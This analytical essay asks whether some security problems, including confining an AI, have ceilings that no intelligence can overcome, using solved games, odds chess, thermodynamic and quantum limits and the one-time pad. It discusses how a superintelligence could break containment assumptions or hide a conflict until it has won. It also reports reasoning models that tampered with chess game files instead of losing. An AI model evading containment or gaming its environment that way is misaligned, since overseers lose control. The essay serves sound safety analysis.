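# Whether some security problems have ceilings that greater intelligence cannot overcome

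## What a ceiling on intelligence would be

A security problem has a ceiling if there is a limit on an attacker's chance of success that no amount of intelligence can raise. Tic-tac-toe is the simplest illustration. The game has few positions. Stephen Wolfram counts 6,046 in *Games and Puzzles as Multicomputational Systems*, including those reached by playing on after someone has won. A person can learn the right replies in an afternoon, and then even a perfect opponent can only draw, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive uncontainability*. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether anything people need to protect, such as a bank's computers, an encrypted message or the confinement of an AI system, has such a ceiling.

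The question matters most when the attacker is a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks but still subject to physical law. Defenders could not expect to outthink it, so they would need defences that do not depend on doing so. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, considers the strongest version, a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, within the laws of physics. It notes that any limit on that system also limits everything less intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a weaker version, a system that is more capable than large organisations of people but need not be omnipotent. The dispute is therefore mainly about where the limits lie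 and whether a defender can rely on one.

### Attackers, defenders and threat models

A security problem has a defender, who wants to prevent some outcome, and an attacker, who wants to bring it about. It also needs a threat model, a stated list of what the attacker can do. Without one, the question "is this secure?" has no answer, because any defence fails against an attacker who can do anything.

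The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for online login, lists forbidden outcomes for FAPI 2.0, a set of rules for how applications gain access to people's accounts. These outcomes include logging a user in under the attacker's identity and tricking a user into working with the attacker's resources instead of their own. The foundation then assumes an attacker with very broad capabilities and asks whether the rules still prevent those outcomes.

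The attacks a threat model excludes matter as much as the powers it grants the attacker. An earlier draft from the OpenID Foundation (2021) assumes that TLS, the encryption between a browser and a website, is secure. It acknowledges that a major flaw in TLS would let an attacker on the network compromise practically every session. The draft also doesn't cover an attacker who obtains a secret key through somebody's mistake. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the general threat model for the internet, which has a larger exclusion. As Farrell (2019) recalls in a later draft, it assumes that nobody has broken into the computers at either end of the conversation, although many real attacks begin with such a break-in.

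### The definition

Fix a defender, a forbidden outcome and a threat model. For an attacker of capability k, let V(k) be the highest probability of success that the attacker can reach with any strategy the threat model allows. V never falls as k rises, because a cleverer attacker can always copy a duller one. The problem has a ceiling if there is some number c, smaller than 1, such that

V(k) ≤ c for every k.

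Against a careful tic-tac-toe player, c is zero, but in other cases it can be higher. For example, a safe might have a four-digit code chosen at random and lock permanently after three wrong guesses. An attacker who can only guess has a 3 in 10,000 chance of opening it, regardless of intelligence.

A ceiling must hold "for every k", including levels of capability that nobody has tried. If the best human burglars and the best AI systems of the day all fail to open some other safe, we learn about V at their levels of capability, but nothing directly about V at higher levels. Establishing a ceiling requires an argument that covers attackers nobody has met, which is why the serious candidates come from mathematics and physics rather than from a record of failed attacks.

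The definition works even if intelligence is not a single quantity that a number k could measure. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that intelligence is not a simple scalar and that greater intelligence may not always turn into greater power. If k is a label for attackers instead of a score, the definition requires that no attacker of any kind, working within the threat model, does better than c.

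A ceiling on a security problem also differs from a limit on how intelligent machines can become. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) models AI systems that help to build their own successors, and he expects that something would eventually stop the explosive phase. Capability might follow an S-curve and flatten near an upper bound, though Ord allows that this plateau could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Such a plateau would cap k, the attacker's capability, whereas a ceiling caps V however large k becomes.

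### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Diminishing returns, where each increase in intelligence helps less than the one before, are often cited as evidence of a ceiling, but they occur with or without one. Suppose an attacker of capability k succeeds with probability V(k) = k/(k + 1). An attacker of capability 1 then succeeds 50 per cent of the time, one of capability 9 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and one of capability 99 succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The gains shrink quickly, but a capable enough attacker can come arbitrarily close to certain success, so there is no ceiling below certainty. If the same formula is multiplied by 0.3, the gains shrink in the same proportions, but no attacker ever reaches 30 per cent. An observer who sees only that the gains are shrinking cannot tell which of these cases applies.

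*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes an argument of the first kind. It argues that more computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess, but that extra reasoning has diminishing returns in messier parts of the world because reliable information to reason from is limited. This is plausible, but as it stands it shows only that V rises slowly. It is also less reassuring for defenders than it seems, because breaking into a computer system is largely a coding problem, and coding is one of the paper's examples of where more computing power helps.

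Diminishing returns sometimes end at a ceiling. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially with time, so reducing the initial error brings only logarithmic returns, as Heninger and Johnson note. Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same fixed amount. Forecasts could still be extended indefinitely if measurements could keep improving, but quantum physics limits how small the initial error can be, and therefore how far ahead anyone can forecast.

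### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. In the notation above, if h is the capability of the best human attacker, the headroom is the difference between V(h) and the level that V(k) approaches as k grows.

Heninger and Johnson describe two ways for the headroom above human performance to be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence cannot be very good at it, which is what they mean by a low ceiling. Security requires the attacker's task to be hard in this second way. If a lock is so poor that every burglar opens it, a superintelligence has no headroom over burglars, but the house is still unsafe. Tic-tac-toe fits both descriptions, because avoiding defeat is so easy that people do it perfectly, which makes beating them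 impossible. A good defence would likewise be easy for the defender and hopeless for the attacker.

A system can have a ceiling and still have a great deal of headroom below it. Human attackers might succeed against one once in every thousand attempts, for example, when the highest success rate any attacker could reach is 40 per cent.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sorts tasks by how much room they leave for improvement. There is little room where people already get most of the possible value; her rough estimate is that forks are 95 per cent as good as they can be. There is more room where thinking speed is the bottleneck, or where people use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before the calculator. Contests are awkward to classify because a player can always gain by getting further ahead of the opponent, but neither side ends up better off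 if both improve together. Security is such a contest, so V(k) depends on who is defending, and to claim a ceiling is to claim that one fixed defence holds however far the attacker pulls ahead. Grace guesses that the domains that matter have a lot of headroom, but she calls the question open.

People are also poor judges of how close they are to such a ceiling. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable from November 2025, is about a small-town chess player who believes he has reached the top tier, where everyone knows all the core insights and no one is simply better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master, loses badly, and blames luck. The parable proves nothing about security, but people do make this error. They have trouble seeing the skills they lack, so the top of a scale tends to look nearer than it is.

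Measuring headroom on the wrong task can also mislead, because a ceiling on one skill need not be a ceiling on the attack. A LessWrong commenter replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people cannot predict the weather far ahead, but they manage by finding ways to handle whatever weather comes. Similarly, an attacker who cannot foresee what a guard will do may still have a plan that works whatever the guard does. V measures success at the forbidden outcome, so a ceiling on prediction is a ceiling on V only if every route to that outcome needs the prediction.

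### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich" relative to our own intelligence when its space of options is too large and irregular for us to search through all the best strategies, and when we cannot easily use its known rules to place absolute bounds on what can happen or on which goals a strategist could reach. Nobody should feel confident that such a domain has a ceiling.

Yudkowsky's spectrum runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet to the real world as a whole. As he explains in *Logical game*, the universe of logical chess consists only of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, one player can bribe or drug the other, or move the pieces while he looks away.

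Logical chess shows why the definition needs both conditions. No person can search all its strategies, so it meets the first, but it fails the second because the rules permit firm conclusions without any search. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, however brilliant the player. Yudkowsky therefore counts logical chess as not rich and real-world chess as rich. For the same reason, he ranks real-world tic-tac-toe above logical Go, a vastly more complicated game. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, but the paper, the players and the room belong to a universe in which everything acts on everything else, as when, in his example, a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a pull on the Moon.

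Calling a domain rich means that we cannot rule out an outcome, not that some attacker can achieve it. A rich domain may have a ceiling that nobody has proved. Yudkowsky advises assuming in such cases that a smarter opponent could find the smallest loophole in our reasoning. That is a sensible precaution for an engineer with a great deal at stake, but it is not evidence that the loophole exists.

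### Three positions and three questions

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, argues that some situations cannot be won at any level of intelligence. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he compares them to the Kobayashi Maru, an unwinnable training exercise in *Star Trek*, and gives examples such as a chess player who has only a king and pawns. He thinks a lone machine at war with humanity would be in such a situation, because humanity starts with almost all the resources.

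Yudkowsky agrees that bounds exist inside models such as logical tic-tac-toe, but he thinks they seldom apply to real situations, because almost all of those are rich. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, also accepts that bounds exist but doubts that they matter much. His *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the claim that hard computational problems will keep AI weak. He concludes that those problems show at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent, and that a small advantage can still decide a contest.

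Hoel and Yudkowsky disagree about real situations. Branwen could accept either view, because the stronger side may still win when a limit applies to both. Much confusion comes from treating these views as answers to the same question. There are at least three questions, and the example of the safe with the four-digit code helps distinguish them.

Some abstract problems provably have a ceiling. The guessing game has one because it allows only three guesses at ten thousand possible codes, and an exhaustive search shows that tic-tac-toe has one too. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind most everyday encryption have a ceiling. The only evidence is that people have long tried and failed to solve them.

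Does the physical system that embodies the problem have one? The safe is a steel box with a keypad and an owner. A burglar can drill it, film the owner's hand, or pay the owner for the code. None of these is a guess, so the bound on guessing has no bearing on them. Yudkowsky gives a more exotic case, a tic-tac-toe program that works its own transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes a similar view of hard limits in general: a sufficiently intelligent AI is likelier to find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions around a limit than to break the limit itself. The paper offers this as a judgement and leaves AI of that level outside its scope, but the logic is easy to make exact. If c is the ceiling inside the model, and e(k) is the greatest chance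 that an attacker of capability k can make one of the model's assumptions fail, then

chance of success ≤ c + e(k).

Greater intelligence cannot change c, but it may well raise e(k), and if e(k) approaches 1, the ceiling inside the model gives no protection. On this reading, Hoel is betting that the whole sum stays low in some real situations, and Yudkowsky is betting that we can almost never show that it does.

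A ceiling on an attacker's chance of success helps only if it is low enough, and a ceiling of 90 per cent would be useless as a defence. The *If Anyone Builds It* page argues more generally that limits on AI surely exist but have no reason to be close to the human range. Even a low ceiling may not be enough if the attacker has many targets. An attacker limited to guessing has a 0.03 per cent chance of opening one safe, but with ten thousand such safes, each with its own random code, the chance of opening at least one is about 95 per cent. A bank that insures its customers could tolerate that. If every safe held a sample of the same lethal virus, the defence as a whole would almost certainly fail, even though the ceiling on each safe still held.

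## Solved games and positions that are already lost

Tic-tac-toe has a ceiling because a person can check every way the game might go. Backward induction does this by starting from finished games and working back one move at a time. A finished game scores +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won, and 0 if it is a draw. An unfinished position with X to move gets the highest score among the positions X can reach, because X will choose the best of them. If O is to move, it gets the lowest score among the positions O can reach. A position's score is called its minimax value.

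In the position below it is O's turn. The numbers stand in the empty squares, counting from the top left.

```
X 2 O
4 O 6
X 8 X
```

X can complete the left-hand column at square 4 or the bottom row at square 8. If O blocks one of these squares, X wins at the other. If O plays 2 or 6 instead, X can win at either. All four moves lead to +1, so the position is lost even for a superintelligence playing O.

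O went wrong one move earlier, when X held two opposite corners, 1 and 9, and O held only the centre. O took the corner at 3, threatening to complete a diagonal at 7. X had to block there, and the block created both of X's threats. The other free corner would have lost in the same way. O could have drawn by taking any of the four side squares, because each player must then keep blocking the other until the board is full. O's six choices therefore had values of +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the position had the lowest of these values, 0.

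A player who always moves to a position with the best available value is certain of at least that result, because the value is calculated against the opponent's strongest replies and other replies cannot make the result worse for the player. If the starting position is a draw and the defender follows this rule, an attacker who needs to win has V(k) = 0 for every k.

### Checkers, Othello and chess endings

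The same reasoning applies in principle to other games in which players take turns and nothing is hidden or left to chance. Most have too many positions to list; checkers, for example, has about 5 × 10²⁰. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their computation began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

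"Checkers Is Solved" describes a computer proof that each player can force at least a draw. Some programs computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 3.9 × 10¹³ positions, by starting with one piece on the board and adding one at a time. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions with known results. This search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the total. It could skip most of the others because proving that a player can draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the player's other replies don't need to be examined.

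Checkers is "weakly solved", meaning that a strategy is known for securing the result from the start of the game. In a "strongly solved" game, such as awari, a computer has worked out the result of every position that can arise. In Hex on a large board, the first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy, so the game is neither weakly nor strongly solved.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, with a draw as the result. Takizawa chose 2,587 early positions whose results would together determine the game's result, and established those results by solving about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares. The programs searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Takizawa accepts that a processor or memory fault could have introduced an error but thinks it extremely unlikely that one would change the result.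 The programs and raw output are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

Chess is much further from a solution, since Schaeffer and colleagues put its number of positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, but endings with few pieces have been solved. According to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess, the tables for seven-piece endings cover 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions and take up 18.4 terabytes. Lichess explains, in describing a partial set for eight pieces, that programs build such tables by working backwards from checkmate and other known wins. In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (single turns by either player) before White makes a winning capture. It is hard to imagine a person finding that win, but no defence can prevent it.

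These solutions guarantee at least the stated result, within the rules, to a player who follows them exactly, even against a perfect opponent. But if the opponent blunders, the checkers proof may not show how to win, and Takizawa's program may also miss the chance, because each only had to secure a draw. Takizawa proposed a stricter standard, a program that always finds the best move, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) applies such a standard to Othello on a smaller 6×6 board.

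A solution also protects only a player who has it. Checkers is a draw under perfect play, but Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, still lost three games between 1950 and 1991.

### Hoel's king and pawns

Erik Hoel uses lost positions to argue that people should worry less about superintelligence. In an essay published in The Intrinsic Perspective by 23 May 2021, he grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine could be 100 times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve. He then imagines playing chess against it with a full set of pieces while it has only a king and pawns. He is not a practised player, but he expects to win easily by trading off whatever the machine has left.

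Hoel's other example is StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He concedes that the machine would win from an equal start, but thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. The machine might think 100 times faster, but the game would run at the same speed for both sides. He concludes in The Intrinsic Perspective that intelligence is only one of many things that decide a contest, and often not a very important one. He compares a lone machine at war with humanity to a StarCraft player who starts with a single unit on a map that the opponent's bases already cover.

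The tic-tac-toe position proves Hoel right that some handicaps defeat any intelligence. Nobody has proved this for the king-and-pawns game, which starts with far too many pieces for any existing table, but he would almost certainly win it. His claim about small handicaps is much less secure, because the 30-second figure is a guess that no games have tested. Chess has far better evidence, because strong players have long given up pieces, or "given odds", to make games against weaker players more even.

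### Engines that give away pieces

In a small experiment in 2023, described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human, with some of the engine's pieces removed. titotal estimated a personal Elo rating of about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and 3549 for Stockfish. Differences in Elo rating predict results, and the gap between titotal and Stockfish implies that titotal had less than a one in a million chance of winning from an equal start. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about twenty games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about thirty more games to get a win. titotal also played a few games in which Stockfish was missing only a knight,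 and lost them all.

titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome. That may well be so, but the experiment measured what Stockfish could do with a missing queen, which is less than what the best possible attacker could do. Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect opponent. When every move loses to a perfect opponent, this gives little reason to prefer a move that sets a trap for a human. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* made much the same criticism and pointed to engines that play as if their opponents are good but imperfect.

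Those engines are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that, as The Spectator explains, builds on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. They avoid even trades and keep the board complicated. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes how the developers first adjusted the settings of ordinary Leela networks and later trained a network specifically for games with missing pieces.

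The handicap that a chess engine can overcome has grown quickly. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the project and writes as lkaufman, recalled a discussion about a decade earlier in which most computer-chess enthusiasts concluded that no engine could ever give a knight to any human in the world and win a rapid match. According to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, by December 2024 nobody had even tied a match against Leela's knight-odds version at any speed, although one anonymous grandmaster had come close, losing 5.5 to 4.5.

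Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports on three matches, with larger handicaps, against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which Leela started without a queen. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, he lost 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. He had expected the rook handicap to help him more than it did.

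*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes 31 games played in November 2025 in which the chess engine Leela started without a rook. Fast games favour the engine, so each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela still played at blitz speed. The humans had an average rating of 2166 and could win prize money. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating (the level of play implied by the results) of 2321. The project estimates that a player would need a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds in these slow games, or about 2600 if Leela gave up a knight instead. In earlier blitz games at rook odds against players in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, which implies a performance rating of 2909.

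In March 2024, *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* had put the rook-odds engine's blitz rating at about 2645, according to that discussion. The two blitz ratings come from different scales and time limits, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress.

In another contest, in early 2026, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, most of them at three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games on those terms, and only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead. He won by 20 points to 14 after losing on the first day.

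### Lost against perfect play, lost against a person

Leela was almost certainly lost in the minimax sense at the start of all these games. That value describes what happens when the other side makes no mistakes, and people make them. Suppose a player with a winning position must find a good enough move n times in a row, and fails each time with probability ε. The chance of keeping the win is then

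(1 − ε)ⁿ.

In the queen-for-knight games, it took more than 70 moves on average to defeat Leela. A player with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake on each of 70 moves would keep the win about half the time. With a 0.1 per cent chance, the player would keep it 93 per cent of the time. This model is crude, because one mistake often loses only part of a large lead, but it shows how a better engine can still help the losing side. The engine can prolong the game, which gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake, and complicate it, which makes a mistake on each move more likely. Neither requires any change in the position's minimax value.

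The Jerusalem games are consistent with this. No player won at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. Most of Leela's wins came from complications that a master could usually work out with enough time. According to Leela Chess Zero, the difference between blitz and slow games at rook odds is about 600 rating points, slightly more than the usual estimate for ordinary chess.

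A handicap is also worth more to a defender who knows how to use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A defender with a complete solution and a computer to follow it would have an ε of zero, so no attacker could win from a lost position, however intelligent. If the defender has no such solution, the attacker can still have a good chance of winning from a position that is lost in theory.

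Hoel's point about extreme handicaps still holds. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela, after several failed attempts, when the engine played without its bishops and knights. The post's author adds that Leela usually loses once it is down to a couple of pieces, but suspects that the engine could improve moderately, partly by studying a particular opponent's past games to learn their likely mistakes. Some handicap is probably too large for any engine to overcome against a careful amateur, but titotal's results with Stockfish greatly underestimate it.

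Small handicaps, however, have mattered far less than Hoel's argument requires. A knight is a large advantage between equals, yet Leela can start without one and still beat most grandmasters. There is also some evidence against Hoel in strategy games like his StarCraft example, where humans are more intelligent than the computer players. A commenter on titotal's essay noted that these games often give the computer players extra resources at the harder levels, and that people reliably beat them anyway.

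None of this shows how large a handicap a lone machine would face against humanity. titotal thinks it could be enormous if people discovered the machine early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers, but concedes that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. Chess players also know that a game has begun and can see every piece, but another of titotal's commenters objected that a superintelligence would not let people learn there was a fight until it had secured victory. One of Hoel's readers thought it more likely that people would just give it control.

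### Moves that are not in the rules

Backward induction evaluates only the moves included in the analysis. In the tic-tac-toe position above, all four of O's legal moves led to a win for X, so the position's value was +1. Suppose that O can also threaten X until X resigns. This fifth option has a value of −1, so the position's value falls to −1 and O wins, even though the analysis of the four legal moves was correct.

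Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe program, which turns its transistors into a radio, makes a fifth move of this sort. People may recognise such moves only in retrospect. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house, who could understand a plan to bring in cold water from a river but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because the facts that explain why it works were still unknown. A defender who lists every move an attacker might make could be in the same position. Anyone who relies on a solved game therefore also needs a reason to believe the attacker must play that game.

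AI systems well short of superintelligence have already broken the rules when faced with a lost position. In 2025 Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research put several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, into losing chess positions against Stockfish. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that they tampered with the game's files instead of losing in a substantial fraction of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

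The models could access the files, so the experiment is weak evidence about what they could do against a well-protected game. It is better evidence about what a player may try when every legal move loses. The software around the game has to prevent the player from altering the board directly, and a proof about chess cannot show whether that software works.

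## Limits set by physical law and by missing information

Nobody knows how to break the laws of physics the way a chess player can break the rules by tampering with the board. If a physical law rules out an outcome, no plan an attacker devises can achieve it. Missing information can be just as firm a limit. When nothing the attacker can observe depends on the secret, no amount of thought will recover it. Both limits hold regardless of the attacker's skill, which makes them good candidates for a ceiling.

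### Light, energy and heat

Nothing that carries information travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Some car locks use this limit to stop thieves who relay the car's signal by radio to a key in the owner's house, then relay the key's reply back to the car. The car sends an unpredictable challenge and times the answer. If the right answer returns within 20 nanoseconds, the key is at most 3 metres away. A relay to a key 50 metres away needs at least 333 nanoseconds, however good the thief's equipment.

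Conservation of energy means that a machine cannot use more energy than it has stored or receives. This limits an attacker's computing only if computing has a minimum energy cost. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that one kind of step does. Erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before, releases at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat. Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit of unknown value has two possible states, and an erased bit has one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must take up the disorder that the bit has lost, and they take it up as heat.

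### Counting through every key

AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, scrambles a message under a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An attacker who intercepts the message can try one key after another until sensible text appears, a method known as brute force. As Riedinger (2026) explains in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, a conventional computer that steps through the keys with a counter must erase one bit per key on average. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, each erasure costs at least 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules. The minimum for trying every key is therefore

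2¹²⁸ × 2.87 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 10¹⁶ joules for 128-bit keys, and

2²⁵⁶ × 2.87 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules for 256-bit keys.

A large power station generates 10¹⁶ joules in about four months, so the first amount is attainable. The second equals the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²⁰ years, which is about 20 billion times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through the search, which halves both figures but changes neither conclusion.

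The lower figure is too low for an attacker on Earth, because a refrigerator would have to move the computer's heat from 3 kelvin up to about 300. The work this takes brings the total energy to what a computer running at 300 kelvin would use. Searching all the 128-bit keys would then take about 10¹⁸ joules, or roughly 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year.

This calculation gives a ceiling of the kind defined earlier. An attacker with E joules can test at most E/(kT ln 2) keys, so for an n-bit key

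chance of success ≤ E / (2ⁿ kT ln 2).

The energy supply E is part of the threat model, and the formula has no term for intelligence. Riedinger considers an attacker who collects all the light the Sun will emit in its remaining 5 billion years. This attacker would have about a 3 in 100 billion chance of finding a 256-bit key.

In *The Doghouse* (2009), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reprints a well-known version of this argument from his 1996 textbook. He calculates that the Sun's energy output over a year could run a 187-bit counter through all its values, and that the energy of a typical supernova, excluding neutrinos, could do the same for a 219-bit counter. He concludes that brute-force attacks on 256-bit keys will be infeasible until computers are "built from something other than matter ...".

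Schneier also told a reader that conventional computers cannot search 128-bit keys. The speed of present machines supports this claim, although Landauer's limit does not show it. Jaques (2024), a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, estimates that the Bitcoin network, a worldwide collection of machines that mostly repeat one short function, performs 2⁶⁹ computations per second. At that rate, 2¹²⁸ trials would take about 18 billion years. Better engineering could shorten that time, so the speed of present machines does not set a ceiling.

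### Computers that do not erase

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, which a computer can avoid. Goldberg (2001) objected to Schneier's argument on these grounds in *septillion operations per second*, a message to a cryptography mailing list.

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Three pairs of inputs give an output of 0, so nobody can recover the inputs from that output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the step backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps. It works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which returns its working memory to a blank state without erasing anything. A reversible machine could test a key, record whether it fits, undo the test and move on to the next. In principle, it could use arbitrarily little energy per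 key if it ran slowly enough.

Computing quickly does require some energy, because a system needs a minimum amount to change state within a given time. Riedinger's formula for conventional search includes a separate term for this, which is tiny. If testing a key took one step, machines that together tried all 2²⁵⁶ keys over 5 billion years would need to hold about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, which the Sun gives off in a third of a second. The machines might be able to recover that energy at the end. Nobody knows how to build them, but a ceiling has to hold even against attackers who do, and the 10²⁰ years of sunlight would not stop those attackers.

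### Grover's search

A quantum computer also weakens the key-search calculation, by reducing the number of steps. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that picks out one right answer among N candidates in about (π/4)√N steps. The computer holds all the candidates at once, each with a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability that a measurement will produce that candidate. All the amplitudes start out equal. In each step, a circuit that recognises the right answer reverses the sign of that answer's amplitude, and the computer then reflects every amplitude about their average.

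With four candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the right one gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with an average of 1/4. Reflecting the amplitudes about 1/4 turns each 1/2 into 0 and −1/2 into 1, so a measurement is certain to produce the right answer after one test. A person guessing with one test would succeed only a quarter of the time. When the number of candidates, N, is large, each early step adds about 2/√N to the right amplitude, so the number of steps grows with √N. A 128-bit key needs about 2⁶⁴ steps and a 256-bit key about 2¹²⁸.

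In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues that this speed-up has little practical value because the steps have to run one after another. Dividing the keys among 65,536 ordinary computers makes a search 65,536 times faster, but dividing them among the same number of quantum computers makes it only 256 times faster. Valsorda finds that breaking one AES-128 key in ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum computers, each performing a million operations in sequence every second for the whole period without a fault. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise expects AES-128 to remain secure for decades.

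These estimates depend on how long a sequence of operations a quantum computer can complete. NIST considers limits of 2⁴⁰, 2⁶⁴ and 2⁹⁶ operations, which it equates with running for about a year, a decade and a millennium. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Jaques and others that, at the 2⁹⁶ limit, a search for an AES-128 key does not need to be split among machines. Valsorda's figure of 140 trillion machines therefore depends on assumed hardware speeds, and a superintelligence might design better hardware.

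Riedinger asks what physics alone requires. He derives a minimum for the work W and time t that a quantum search needs in order to succeed with probability P:

W × t ≥ ħ√(2ⁿP − 1),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Under this bound, a 65-megawatt quantum data centre could conceivably find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. Holding the same data centre to a 1 per cent chance over five years would take a key of 394 bits. A key of 667 bits would give the protection against a quantum computer using the Sun's remaining light that 256 bits give against a conventional one. Beyond about 830 bits, an attacker could not be sure of finding the key before stars stop forming, even by converting all the matter within the cosmic event horizon (the region from which anything could ever reach us) into energy.

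Riedinger's result comes from a single-author preprint and needs more checking than Landauer's. If it is right, Schneier's conclusion about 256-bit keys holds for conventional computers but not for every machine that known physics allows. Longer keys would restore the ceiling with little extra work for encryption, because each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. But all these figures assume a brute-force search, and no law of physics rules out a mathematical weakness in the cipher that could let an attacker skip most of the keys.

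### The one-time pad

Brute force works because the attacker can recognise the right key when it produces sensible text. A one-time pad prevents this. The sender and receiver share a pad, which is a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender adds the pad to the message letter by letter, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and going back to 0 after 25. The receiver subtracts the pad to recover the message, and both then destroy the pad.

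With the key TRMWH, the message LEAVE becomes EVMRL. Other keys give the same ciphertext from other messages:

| Key | Message | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| TRMWH | LEAVE | EVMRL |
| AITNU | ENTER | EVMRL |
| RHVYE | NORTH | EVMRL |

There are 26⁵, or 11,881,376, possible keys, and each decrypts EVMRL to a different string. An attacker who tried them all would get every possible five-letter string, with nothing to indicate which one the sender wrote.

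In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon of Bell Labs gave an exact definition of this property. A system has perfect secrecy if intercepting a ciphertext leaves the probability of every message exactly as it was before. Write P(M) for the probability of a message M before the interception and P(M | E) for its probability once the attacker has seen the ciphertext E. Bayes' theorem gives

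P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E).

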